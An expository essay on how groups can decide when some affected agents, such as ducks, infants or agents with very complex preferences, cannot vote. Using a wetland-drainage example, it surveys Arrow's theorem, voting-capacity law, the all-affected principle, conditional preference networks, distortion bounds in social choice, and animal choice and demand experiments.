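# Collective decisions among agents with very different minds: alternatives to voting

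## What a ballot requires of a voter

A collective decision is a single choice that settles something for many agents, such as a tax rate, a verdict or the route of a road. An agent, in the broad sense, is any being or system with preferences or interests that the decision can affect, including voters, infants, ducks and companies. Voting is the most familiar way for a group to decide, and much of social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, developed around it. But some agents cannot use a ballot, and others can use one but want things too complex to express on it. Social choice theorists, animal welfare scientists and political philosophers have proposed other ways to include both kinds of agents in a decision. Knowing exactly where voting fails helps in judging those proposals.

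Suppose a town has to decide whether to drain a wetland (A), flood it seasonally (B) or leave it alone (C). One resident wants dry ground to build on, and a duck nests in the reeds. The table gives made-up utilities, which are numbers for how strongly each of them prefers each option. Each row has its own scale, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the resident's 6 and the duck's 4 can't be compared directly.

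| | A: drain | B: flood seasonally | C: leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Duck | 0 | 3 | 4 |

A third agent has no row. It cares about twenty details of the plan, such as where the sluices go, how long the spring flood lasts and who may cut the reeds, and its preference about one detail depends on how the others are settled. A long flood suits it if the sluices are at the north end but is disastrous for it if they are at the south.

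### Rankings, rules and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theorists describe a decision like this with a preference profile and an aggregation rule. A preference profile lists each agent's ranking of the options. An aggregation rule is a function that takes any admissible profile and returns a collective result. Majority rule is one example, and so is dictatorship, which always returns the ranking of one fixed person. Even with three voters and two options, there are 6,561 possible rules if a tie counts as a result, by the counting formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Theorists therefore write down conditions that a good rule should meet and work out which rules meet them.

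The wetland example shows how little information a profile of rankings may contain. The resident ranks A over B over C, and the duck ranks C over B over A. Under pairwise majority voting, every pair of options ties, one to one. The Borda count, which gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, also ties, with four points for each option. The table shows a fairly obvious compromise that the rankings leave out. B takes the resident six tenths of the way from the worst option to the best, and the duck three quarters of the way.

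More agents bring a different problem. Let one resident rank the options A, B, C, a neighbour B, C, A, and another neighbour C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority goes round in a circle. Nicolas de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that majority voting is not the only culprit. Arrow looked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking and meets five conditions:

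- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a complete ranking without circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- There is no dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

With three or more options, no such rule exists.

The economist Amartya Sen attributed this result to how little information rankings alone contain. Every procedure uses some kinds of information and ignores others, as Sen notes in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*, and majority decision pays no direct attention to how intensely anyone prefers anything. But Sen also proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains if the rule receives full utilities but may not compare one agent's with another's, as in the wetland table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of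 Philosophy, any one of three kinds of information makes it possible to avoid the impossibility: whether one agent is better off than another, how one agent's gain compares in size with another's loss, or whether each agent's welfare under an option is above or below a fixed zero point. Getting such information across species is itself a hard problem.

The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes voting from an official's comparison of how well everybody would fare under each option. Voters may be able to provide only a ranking, while the official may use whatever richer evidence there is. A duck can't provide a ranking when asked, so anyone representing it has to work from evidence about its welfare. There is little sense in reducing that evidence to a ranking before using it.

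Restricting the range of inputs is another way around Arrow's theorem. The three wetland options lie on a line from dry to wet. If every agent has a favourite point on that line and likes options less the further they lie from it, majority voting cannot produce a cycle, and with an odd number of agents the median agent's favourite beats every other option, as Duncan Black proved in 1948. The resident and the duck meet this condition. The third agent probably does not, since there is no reason to expect twenty interlocking details to fit a single order that every agent shares.

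### Four demands on the voter

A marked ballot adds a voter's preference to the decision only if the voter can understand the options, rank them, understand that the mark helps decide which one comes about, and communicate the choice in a form that the people counting can read. Nobody tests ordinary adults for these abilities, but courts and psychiatrists have had to define them for people whose capacity is in doubt, and their tests give a fair idea of what voting requires in practice.

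In 2001 a US federal court held in the Maine case Doe v. Rowe that people are incompetent to vote only if they cannot understand the nature and effect of voting well enough to make an individual choice. The *Competence Assessment Tool for Voting (CAT-V)* turns that standard into an interview of about five minutes. The interviewer asks the person to imagine that it is election day for governor and to say what the people of the state will do to pick the winner. Another part of the interview, which appears in Psychiatric News' *Determining Capacity to Vote*, describes two candidates. One would raise taxes to pay for health insurance and schools. The other thinks the government should make it easier for employers to offer insurance rather than provide it itself. The person has to compare the two and consider how the choice would affect their own life. Among 33 patients of an Alzheimer's clinic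 who answered questions like these, those with mild dementia generally still had the capacity to vote, most of those with severe dementia did not, and those in between varied a great deal. Whether patients wanted to vote was a poor predictor of whether they had the capacity to do so.

The law does not require all four abilities. The Maine court required only understanding and choice, and the psychiatrists added the questions on reasoning and personal consequences for comparison. California, Maine, Maryland, Nevada and New Mexico require even less. They have adopted versions of a standard under which a person lacks capacity only if he or she cannot communicate, with or without help, a specific desire to take part in voting (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2020). That is a sensible test of whom a state may turn away from the polls, but a person could pass it and still be unable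 to tell the candidates apart, so it does not establish that the person's mark on the ballot means anything.

A duck meets almost none of a ballot's requirements. It cannot understand a plan for next year's water levels, does not know that marks on paper can change those levels, and cannot make the mark. It does have something like a ranking, because given a wet field and a dry one, it will go to one of them.

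Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka count many animals as political participants, because animals express what they want through behaviour and shape the terms of life with humans, sometimes just by being present. Vink (2019), in *The open society and its animals*, reviews the dispute over this view and sides with Angie Pepper, who holds that an act is political only if whoever performs it intends to affect political institutions. Vink compares stray dogs that ride the Moscow subway, against the rules, to an imaginary tourist who carries a heavy suitcase onto the train without knowing that there is a weight limit. Neither the tourist nor the dogs are protesting against the rule they break. Pepper's condition seems right for ballots, since a mark made by someone with no idea of its effect is no evidence of which outcome that voter wants. But it hardly affects Donaldson and Kymlicka's main concern,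 that a dog's refusals and detours are evidence of what the dog wants.

An infant also fails all four demands, and the few preferences it can express, such as for milk or a familiar face, have little to do with policy. Adults with severe cognitive disability are harder to generalise about. Such a person may have firm preferences about where to live and with whom, and may be able to communicate them to a long-term carer. Donaldson and Kymlicka describe this kind of agency, which people exercise through others whom they trust and who know how to interpret them. Someone in this position can rank familiar options and communicate the ranking, but cannot relate those options to a candidate or a drainage plan, or connect a mark on a ballot with its effect. Their ballot would therefore record none of the preferences that the carer could have reported.

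The third agent understands the wetland better than anyone, knows what a vote does and can write, but it has trouble ranking the options. "Flood seasonally" covers many different plans, some of which the agent would love and some of which it would like less than draining, so it can't say whether it prefers flooding to draining until someone fixes the details. If each of the twenty details has just two settings, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, complete plans. A ballot that asks for a ranking of three options allows only six answers, leaving ties aside. Twenty separate yes-or-no votes would not solve the problem either, because the agent's answer about the flood depends on how the vote about the sluices turns out. Describing how the details interact two at a time takes 190 numbers, one for each pair, and describing interactions among three details would take more.

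### Preferences, interests and feelings

At best, a ballot records what voters prefer. An agent's interest is what is good for it, which may not be what it prefers. The philosopher Raymond Frey held that nobody has an interest in a thing without desiring it, and concluded that animals have no interests. Alasdair Cochrane, whose answer Vink adopts, replied that by this definition a baby has no interest in a measles vaccination, and smoking isn't against a smoker's interests. Cochrane ties interests to sentience, because a being that can feel has a life that goes better or worse for it, and so has an interest in its going better. He adds that animals would have interests even under Frey's definition, since a dog that begs for food and a rabbit that bites the bars of its cage evidently want something.

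Someone designing a decision procedure can't always learn what is good for a participant from its behaviour. Careful observation of a baby would never reveal that it needs a vaccine, and a duck might prefer the pond with more food even when the water there is foul.

The word "preference" covers several states, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others. Pleasure and pain are feelings that are good or bad to have. A felt desire is a pull towards something, or a push away from it, that grips the attention and readies the body to act. A choice-based preference is what the agent picks, or would pick, from the available options. The three usually occur together, but people sometimes drag themselves to appointments they feel no desire to attend. The philosopher Chris Heathwood has argued that choices matter little in themselves because someone can choose a thing without being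 genuinely attracted to it.

Scientists and philosophers disagree about which animals have conscious pleasure, pain and felt desire. The case is strongest for mammals, nearly as strong for birds, and weaker but not negligible for reptiles, amphibians, fishes, octopuses and insects. Some of the more striking evidence comes from a 1995 study in which Carey and Fry rewarded pigs with food for pressing one lever repeatedly when a drug had made them anxious, and for alternating between two levers when it had not. The pigs then also pressed one lever repeatedly when other things made them anxious. Rats likewise treat anxiety from a drug, a predator and defeat by a rival as alike. Mason and Lavery (2022) warn that an animal might do this without awareness, much as people with blindsight guess correctly about things they do not consciously see.

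Which animals have choice-based preferences depends on what counts as a choice. If a choice requires only voluntary control guided by feelings, then practically every animal with feelings and that kind of control qualifies, presumably including ducks. If it requires planning ahead, fewer animals qualify, and the best evidence comes from apes and from crows and their relatives. Honeybees make it hard to draw a clear line. A bee that watches another's waggle dance learns the direction, distance and quality of what the other bee found, and may or may not go there, so if bees are conscious of anything, that bee is conscious of a rough plan.

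### Whose interests should count

A duck may have feelings, desires and choices and still have no claim to a say in a town council's decisions. Political philosophers call the question of who should have a say the boundary problem, and Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* sets out the three main answers. The all-affected principle holds that a decision is democratic if it gives a say to all and only those it affects. The other two answers replace those affected with those subject to the decision, or with those who share national, social or cultural ties. A duck has no nationality, and it is doubtful that a by-law binds it. But draining its wetland affects it more than it affects most voters, so its claim rests on the all-affected principle.

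The best-known defence of that principle is Goodin's 2007 paper *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. By Vink's account, Goodin derives it from the purpose of democracy, which is to protect people's interests, and from the equality that underlies democracy. In a later chapter, *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin asks why electorates follow borders. People who live close together tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, more certainly and over a wider range of matters. Each therefore has a stake in what the others do, and all of them can gain by deciding jointly. Nearness was only ever a proxy for those stakes. It served well enough for a closed country such as Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived, but it serves badly now that states wage war and dump farm surpluses far from home.

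Goodin has foreigners in mind, but his reasoning doesn't depend on species. He conceded this in a 2007 footnote, writing that, depending on one's views about other sentient beings, we ought perhaps to enfranchise nature too. The political philosopher Robert Garner argued explicitly in 2016 that animals belong to the political community because government decisions affect their interests. Vink agrees, but limits the claim to sentient animals that are alive now and live on the state's territory. The limits of time and place are practical, because without them the principle would include most of the world and everyone yet to be born.

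The word "affected" is unclear. Anckar (1982), in *A Definition of Democracy*, asks whether it covers the people lawmakers meant to affect or those they actually affect, whether indirect effects count, and how large an effect has to be. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, also ask whether a merely possible effect is enough. Anckar gives the example of a state of 200 million people that invades one of 5 million. If only these two populations count as affected, and most of the larger one is in favour, the invasion qualifies as democratic.

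Counting heads goes wrong there because the stakes differ so much. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues more generally that if rights to take part rest on interests, it is by no means obvious that they should be equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey with a mathematical counterpart. In a choice between two options, majority rule maximises total utility when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to what he or she stands to gain or lose. Under this rule the duck might outweigh many joggers who like the view, if someone could measure its stake on the same scale as theirs.

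*Defining the demos* rejects the whole approach. It argues that democratic procedures are about people acting together, so only beings capable of acting together can have a vote, and many beings with interests lack that capacity. It proposes asking instead what a majority may permissibly do to others.

In 1978, the political scientist John D. May drew a distinction that greatly weakens this objection. He separated the people whom a government's acts affect, and whose wishes it must therefore heed, from the people who hold votes and other powers over it. Anckar, whose paper gives a full account of the argument, calls them the subject population and the controlling population. On some issues the subject population will include, in May's phrase, "infants, lunatics, felons and foreigners". The people with power must therefore hold it under arrangements that make them heed everyone else, but being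 affected does not by itself entitle someone to a vote. Vink draws a similar line between active political rights, such as voting, and a passive right to have one's interests considered. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, also separates the competence of voters from the problem of beings that cannot take part but that proxies might represent.

May's scheme fits the duck less well than it first appears to, because it is about wishes. May defined democracy as a necessary match between what governments do and what the affected people want, and rejected the idea of a government that serves people's needs whatever they want. Anckar agrees with May, arguing that each person is the final judge of what he or she wants, and asks only that the wishes be informed. That rule is good for the resident, but the baby has no wish about vaccines for a government to match. For such agents,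 one has to define the subject population by interests, and somebody else must judge what those interests are.

Those in power may still ignore the interests of those who cannot vote. In 1825 James Mill argued that regular elections would tie representatives' interests to those of the community, and proposed denying the vote to anyone whose interests were already included in other people's, by which he meant children and women. Whether or not that works for families, it cannot work in the wetland, because the resident and the duck rank the options in opposite orders. Vink prefers to rely on legal rights. Children do not vote, but 196 countries have ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which limits what a parliament may do to them. Such rights guarantee a minimum of protection. If the duck had a right to keep its home, the town could not choose A. But the right would not settle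 whether to flood the wetland seasonally or leave it alone. To decide that, the town would need some idea of how much the difference matters to the duck.

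## What is lost when agents report little or nothing

An agent that cares about twenty yes-or-no details of the wetland plan has 1,048,576 complete plans to rank. There are N factorial ways to rank N plans, so recording one ranking takes log₂(N!) bits, about 19.5 million in this case. That fits in less than three megabytes, but the agent has to work out the ranking first. Comparing two plans yields at most one bit, so the agent needs at least 19.5 million comparisons. At one a second, that takes more than seven months without a break.

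### Voting on one issue at a time

Electorates that face several issues usually vote on each one separately. In California in 2012, for example, voters decided eleven referenda on the day they voted for president (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018, *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*). Voting separately keeps the ballot short, but it can produce a result that nobody wants.

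Suppose the town votes separately on a car park, a boardwalk and a bird hide beside the wetland. Each of three residents wants exactly two of them and thinks that all three together would ruin the place. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, their votes are 110, 101 and 011. Every project passes by two votes to one, so the town builds all three (111), a combination that nobody voted for and that every resident likes least. If they had judged each project on its own merits and cared equally about all of them, 111 would have been a decent compromise, because each resident would have got their way on two projects out of three. The result is bad because each resident's opinion of a project depends on which others are built, and they can't express that in separate votes.

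The town could instead vote in sequence, announcing the result on the car park before it votes on the boardwalk. This helps residents whose view of the boardwalk depends on the car park, but not those whose view of the car park depends on the boardwalk. Researchers have often ruled out bad results from sequential voting by assuming that everyone's dependencies fit one common order, a condition Lukasiewicz and Malizia call quite restrictive.

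### Conditional preferences

A CP-net, or conditional preference network, lets an agent describe such dependencies without ranking every outcome. It is a diagram with a point for each issue, an arrow from one issue to another when the first affects preferences about the second, and a small table of preferences at each point. In Lukasiewicz and Malizia's example, a diner prefers meat to fish whatever the wine, and prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Each of these three statements compares dinners that differ in only one respect. Together, they rank all four dinners from best to worst: meat with red, meat with white, fish with white, and fish with red.

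This can greatly reduce how much an agent has to report. If each of the twenty wetland details depends on at most two others, no table has more than four rows, and 80 short statements are enough to cover the million plans. The reduction shrinks as the dependencies multiply. A detail that depends on all nineteen others needs a table of 524,288 rows.

A CP-net may also leave plans unranked. Suppose an agent prefers a long flood to a short one and tall reeds to cut ones, whatever else the town decides. Those two preferences do not determine whether it would rather have a long flood with cut reeds or a short flood with tall ones. The agent would also have to state how much each detail matters, which a CP-net cannot record.

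Combining the CP-nets of many agents is hard even for a computer. Comparing whole plans avoids the bad results of issue-by-issue voting, but Lukasiewicz and Malizia proved that checking whether a majority prefers one plan to another is NP-complete, so every known general method can become drastically slower as the number of issues grows. Checking whether one plan beats all the others is harder still. Both results hold even when every issue has just two settings and no dependencies run in a circle. Unanimity is easier to check because a single dissenter is enough to rule it out, and a computer can quickly tell whether one plan is best for everybody.

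### Leaving options unranked

Arrow's theorem assumes that every agent ranks every pair of options. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) shows that letting agents leave some pairs unranked does little to escape the theorem. The group can then meet Arrow's other conditions without a dictator by preferring x to y only if everyone does. But the resident and the duck disagree about every pair of wetland options, so under this rule the group would have no preference at all.

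Endriss and Grandi prove that, with three or more options, every rule that meets the conditions is an oligarchy like this one, in which the group counts x as at least as good as y exactly when every member of some fixed set of agents does. If the set includes everyone, the group will often be deadlocked, and if it is smaller, the agents outside it have no influence.

The town can't stop at deadlock, because something will happen to the wetland whatever the town does. Pini and colleagues proved in 2009 that if the group's ordering must contain an option at least as good as all the others, or one at least as bad, dictatorship is the only rule left. Doyle and Wellman had proved the same in 1991 for groups that must rank every pair of options that at least one agent ranks. Weaker requirements on the group's ordering don't help much either. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) reviews theorems showing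 that some agents still have vetoes when the group's preferences need only be free of cycles.

Arrow's requirement that the group settle each pair of options in isolation is the more promising condition to relax. Endriss and Grandi examine a proposal from work on merging beliefs that escaped the theorem, and they trace its success to a weakened form of this requirement. The proposal also changed the completeness requirement, but that change had no effect.

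### Measuring the loss

These theorems establish which rules are possible, but they don't measure how bad a decision can be when ballots omit something. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure, called distortion. They assumed that each agent has a utility for every option but reports only the ranking that those utilities imply. The distortion of a rule R is the worst ratio between the welfare the group could have had and the welfare it gets:

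distortion(R) = sup over all u of [ max over x of W(x, u) ÷ W(R(rankings implied by u), u) ]

Here u stands for everyone's utilities, W(x, u) is the sum of those utilities for option x, and "sup" means the largest value the ratio reaches or approaches. A rule with a distortion of 1 would always find the best option.

Suppose the town must choose between draining the wetland and leaving it alone, and each agent's utilities are scaled to add up to 1. The resident gets just over 0.5 from draining and just under 0.5 from leaving the wetland alone. The duck gets 0 from draining and 1 from leaving it alone. Their rankings tie. If the rule picks draining, total welfare is about 0.5, when leaving the wetland alone would have given about 1.5, a ratio of about 3. Picking leaving it alone would be no safer, because a resident who cared a great deal and a duck that hardly minded would have given the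 same two rankings. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives the same calculation for an electorate split in half.

The scaling assumes that the duck and the resident have equal total stakes, which may well be false. *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (Mandal, Shah and Woodruff) likens it to the principle of one voter, one vote. But without some limit on utilities, the duck's loss could be a million times the resident's gain, and no rule that picks a winner from rankings alone, without using chance, could guarantee any fixed share of the best possible welfare. A coin toss between the two options would still achieve at least half of that welfare on average.

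Even with the scaling, the guarantee worsens quickly as the number of options, m, increases. Plurality voting elects the option with the most first places. With n agents, the winner has at least n/m first places, and each of those agents gives it a utility of at least 1/m, because a favourite can't fall below the average. The winner's total welfare is therefore at least n/m². No option can have a total above n, so the best option is at most m² times better than the winner. Anshelevich and colleagues also describe an election in which every deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) does about that badly. Each of m − 2 options is the favourite of an equal share of the agents, and each of the other two is the second choice of half of them. Whichever option the rule picks, some utilities that fit the rankings make another option m(m − 2)/4 times better, which is 90 times better when there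 are 20 options.

Lotteries do much better on average. One simple rule picks an option at random half the time. Otherwise it picks each option with a chance proportional to its score, where an option earns 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. If the best option has a high score, the lottery picks it fairly often. If it has a low score, its total utility must be low too, because an agent who ranks it r-th gives it a utility of at most 1/r, so an option drawn at random won't be much worse. This rule comes within a logarithmic factor of √m, and Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, found a rule that achieves order √m, the best possible. For the million plans, √m is 1,024, while m² is about a trillion.

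Ebadian and colleagues reached that bound with a lottery based on committees in which as many agents as possible have one of their favourites. They explain that such fairness raises total welfare because a rule that gives little weight to the favourites of a large group does badly whenever that group cares strongly and everyone else is nearly indifferent.

Borodin, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* that when agents rank only their t favourites of m options, the best distortion for a lottery is of the order of m/t or √m, whichever is larger. Ranking more than about √m options therefore adds little. When agents name only their favourite, the best guarantee is of order m, which the town can match by drawing an option at random without reading any ballots.

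### Costs as distances

Much better guarantees are possible when different agents' preferences share some structure. In the metric model, agents and options are points in a space, and agents prefer options that are closer to them. The rule receives only each agent's ranking of the options from nearest to farthest, without the positions or distances. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Distortion is now the total distance from the agents to the chosen option, divided by the smallest total that any option achieves.

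An example with two voters shows the limits. One stands halfway between options a and b, leaning very slightly towards a, and the other stands on b. If the options are two units apart, the voters' total distance is 1 + 2 = 3 from a and 1 + 0 = 1 from b. A deterministic rule that picks a has a ratio of 3, and one that picks b does equally badly on the mirror image. A coin toss gives an average total distance of 2, and so a ratio of 2.

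Deterministic rules can achieve a distortion of 3 however many options there are. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved this in 2020, and Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler rule, Plurality Veto. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points, and the last option to run out of points wins.

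The lowest figure that a lottery can guarantee is now known to lie between 2.1126 and 2.1248. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) proved the upper bound in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, in an analysis whose main ideas came from OpenAI's language models. A town might reasonably hesitate to adopt a lottery that gives many options a small chance, including some that most people find unacceptable. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) proves that a lottery between two well-chosen options always does better than 3, though the guaranteed improvement is tiny, and that no two-option lottery can guarantee better than 7/3. If half the voters share a first choice, a simple formula gives a two-option lottery that achieves 7/3.

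*Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (Kempe, 2019) shows that even when agents name only their first choice, a lottery can keep distortion below 3 in the metric model, whereas a deterministic rule has a distortion of at least 2m − 1. The table compares the best possible guarantees.

| Assumption and ballot | Deterministic rule | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities add up to 1, full ranking | order of m² | order of √m |
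| Utilities add up to 1, first choice only | order of m² | order of m |
| Metric costs, full ranking | 3 | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
| Metric costs, first choice only | at least 2m − 1 | 3 − 2/m |

Summaries of the ballots can replace the ballots with a modest loss in quality. According to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), a lottery can achieve a metric distortion of 7/3 if it uses only the combined rankings of every three options, 3 if it uses the share of voters on each side of every pair, and 4 if it uses only the majority winner of each pair.

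The metric model suits neighbours who disagree about how wet a field should be. Applied to the resident and the duck, it assumes that one unit of distance is equally bad for both, which their rankings cannot confirm.

### How much to ask

A full ranking is a wasteful way to gather information. A designer may ask any question instead, and an agent that picks one of k possible answers reports log₂ k bits. Mandal and colleagues found that, ignoring logarithmic factors, each agent must report about m/d bits for a rule to reach a distortion of d with deterministic elicitation, where the question is fixed in advance. With randomised elicitation, where the designer draws a question at random and puts it to everyone, each agent must report about m/d³ bits. For the million plans and a distortion of 10, these figures come to roughly 105,000 bits and 1,050 bits, compared with 19.5 million for a ranking.

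These figures assume that each agent's utilities add up to 1, that all agents answer the same question, and that agents know their utilities well enough to answer numerical questions. The deterministic method, for example, asks agents for their top few options with a rounded utility for each. It can reduce distortion to a constant with fewer bits than a full ranking takes, while a ranking can't reduce it below order √m. The second assumption makes a large difference. Mandal and colleagues report that when different agents may get different questions, log₂ m bits each are enough for constant distortion, which is 20 bits for the million plans. They keep the common question because real elections use a common ballot.

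The third assumption is plausible for a company or a piece of software that votes on economic matters, but much less so for a human choosing between politicians, as Kempe points out. Where agents can give numbers, even a few help. Asking each agent for one utility in addition to its ranking reduces distortion from order m² to order m, and asking for about (log m)² utilities reduces it to a constant, according to results that Anshelevich and colleagues survey. In the metric model, a rule that uses how many times farther each agent is from one option than from another can achieve a distortion of 2 instead of 3.

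Agents who can only rank options can save effort by answering in turn. Kempe proved that if everyone reports b bits at once, using the same code, a deterministic rule has a metric distortion of at least (2m − 4)/b − 1. Plurality Veto needs only a first choice and one veto from each voter, about 40 bits for the million plans, and still achieves a distortion of 3, but each voter must wait for the previous one. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) arranges voters in groups that answer simultaneously, and reaches a distortion of at most 2r − 1 in r rounds, for any r of 2 or more. Using more rounds saves bits but weakens the guarantee.

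### When agents report nothing

All these methods assume that every agent can answer if asked. Suppose instead that the wetland decision affects ten residents, who vote, and ninety ducks, who don't. Draining the wetland and leaving it alone are points two units apart, and the farther an option is from an agent, the worse it is for that agent. The residents all vote for draining, but they prefer it only slightly, since each is almost at the midpoint, about one unit from either option. In the worst case, every duck is exactly at "leave alone". The total distance to draining is then about 10 × 1 + 90 × 2 = 190, and the total distance to leaving the wetland alone is about 10 × 1 + 90 × 0 = 10. The town has followed a unanimous vote and chosen the option with about 19 times the total distance.

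More generally, let f be the fraction of agents who report nothing. The average cost of draining is (1 − f) × 1 + f × 2 = 1 + f, and that of leaving the wetland alone is 1 − f. The ratio is therefore

(1 + f) / (1 − f)

which is about 1.2 when a tenth of the agents are silent, 3 when half are, 19 when nine tenths are and 199 when 99 in 100 are.

No other arrangement of the agents gives a worse ratio. Let D be the distance between the options. By the triangle inequality, each silent agent is at most D farther from draining than from leaving the wetland alone. The residents are no farther from draining, so the average extra distance is at most fD. Because each resident prefers draining, each must be at least D/2 from the other option, which makes the average distance to that option at least (1 − f)D/2. Dividing fD by (1 − f)D/2 and adding 1 gives a maximum ratio of (1 + f)/(1 − f), as before.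 Overruling the residents would be riskier, because the town can't rule out that every agent, ducks included, is located exactly at "drain". The average distance to draining would then be zero, and the ratio would have no limit. A lottery that gives "leave alone" any fixed positive chance has the same problem.

A lower bound that Chen and colleagues proved in October 2026 confirms the formula by a different route. Any deterministic procedure with a distortion of at most α, where α is 3 or more, needs at least 2n/(α + 1) bits in total from n agents, however many rounds it takes. Their proof finds a set S of agents who reveal which of two options they prefer, then places them midway between the two options and everyone else at the losing option. The cost ratio is then (2n − |S|)/|S|, where |S| is the number of agents in S. If a fraction f is silent, |S| is (1 − f)n and the ratio becomes (1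 + f)/(1 − f). The bit counts also agree, since a distortion of 3 requires at least n/2 bits and a distortion of 19 at least n/10, which is one bit from every agent who speaks.

Whether silence does such damage in practice depends on its cause. People may abstain because they are indifferent. If all the silent agents stood at the midpoint, the two options would be equally good for them, and the town could safely follow the residents. Silence is also fairly harmless when the silent agents are a random subset. Adopting the first choice of one randomly chosen voter keeps the expected distortion below 3, as Kempe notes, although everyone else stays silent. But this bound holds only if the draw includes everybody. A draw among those able to answer would always pick a resident, and the bound would be 19 again. The ducks are silent because they can't use a ballot, and their preferences about draining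 the wetland they live in are very unlikely to match those of the people who want to build there.

The bound is also too optimistic because nobody in the metric model can lose more than D from the wrong choice. In reality, a duck that loses its nest may lose far more than a resident who misses out on a slightly better view.

Non-unanimous votes make the guarantee worse. It depends on s, the share of all affected agents known to prefer the winning option. In the worst case, those agents all stand at the midpoint, everyone else stands on the losing option, and the ratio is (2 − s)/s. With nine tenths of the agents silent and the residents evenly split, s is 0.05 and the ratio is 39. Software that fills in missing ballots could raise s if its predictions are right, and so could evidence from the ducks' behaviour. If the town learned reliably that all ninety ducks prefer the wetland left alone,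 it could choose that option with s = 0.9, and the worst-case ratio would fall from 19 to about 1.2. Within the metric model, the town would not need to know how strongly the ducks prefer it.

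## Choice and demand experiments: letting animals show what they want

A duck can show what it prefers by walking to one place rather than another, and animal welfare scientists have used such choices in experiments since at least the early 1980s. The simplest experiments show which of two things an animal prefers. Others measure how much work an animal will do to get something, which gives some idea of how much it matters to the animal.

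### From choices to preferences

In a 1948 paper, the economist Paul Samuelson built a theory of consumption on revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose rather than what they say. The inference works only if choices are consistent. An agent that chooses x when y is available should not choose y on another occasion when x is available. Suppose a duck can reach a pond, a flooded field and a dry field, and goes to the pond. After someone fences off the dry field, the duck goes to the flooded field instead. Losing an option it had not chosen has changed its choice between the other two, so no ranking of the three places fits both choices.

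Checking whether an animal reverses its choice between two options can miss an inconsistency. A duck might choose the pond over the flooded field, the flooded field over the dry one, and the dry field over the pond. No ranking fits these choices, even though the duck never reversed one. Majority votes among three residents can form the same kind of circle. Economists therefore also require that an agent's choices contain no circles.

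In a typical choice test, an animal has access to two compartments that differ in one respect, such as the depth of the bedding. After the animal has explored both, the experimenter records how often it enters each one or how long it stays, and swaps the sides from time to time in case it favours one side. Animals rarely make the same choice every time, so the more frequent choice counts as the preferred one, although inferring preferences from inconsistent behaviour is itself a statistical problem. Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues (2020) review such results in *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment*. Mice prefer a lot of bedding to a little, a cage with places to hide and climb to a bare one, and a running wheel floored with plastic mesh to one with metal rods. The mice with plenty of bedding also had less of a stress hormone in their blood, though they behaved much like the mice with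 little bedding.

The biologist Marian Dawkins showed how much such results depend on the animal's state. Hens in her experiments normally preferred a cage with litter on the floor and no food to a wire-floored cage with food. After a period without food, they chose the wire floor. Their choices can still be consistent, because food is worth more to a hungry hen than to a full one. An experimenter could explain away any reversal by supposing that something inside the animal had changed, but the explanation is convincing here because Dawkins controlled the food and so knew when the hens were hungry. A town's ducks may also want different things in different seasons, so testing them only in the nesting season might not show what they want the rest of the year.

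Even when an animal chooses consistently, a choice test shows only how it ranks the options, not how strongly it prefers one to another. A hen that always picks litter over wire might dislike the wire intensely or hardly at all.

### Making the animal pay

In a demand experiment, an animal must work to get one of the options, for example by pressing a lever or pushing open a weighted door. The experimenter starts by requiring little work, increases the amount step by step, and records how often the animal still does it. Ideally the animal lives in the apparatus throughout, because an animal that returns every evening to a cage where it can have the same thing without working may just wait.

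Economists have several ways to turn such records into a measure of value, and Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, in *Using economic techniques to assess what animals value*, applied them to animals. Four matter most here:

- Price elasticity is the slope of the line that best fits a graph of log visits against log price. With a slope of −0.5, a 1% rise in price cuts visits by about 0.5%. Economists associate slopes between 0 and −1 with necessities and steeper ones with luxuries.
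- Reservation price is the highest price that the animal pays.
- Consumer surplus is the area under the demand curve, the graph of visits against price. It represents how much more the animal would have paid for all its visits than it had to.
- Total expenditure is the number of visits at each price multiplied by that price, added up over all the prices.

Suppose a duck lives for four days in an enclosure where one door leads to a pool and another to fresh straw. Both doors get heavier each day, and the duck makes these (invented) numbers of visits:

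| Door weight | 100 g | 200 g | 400 g | 800 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Straw | 32 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

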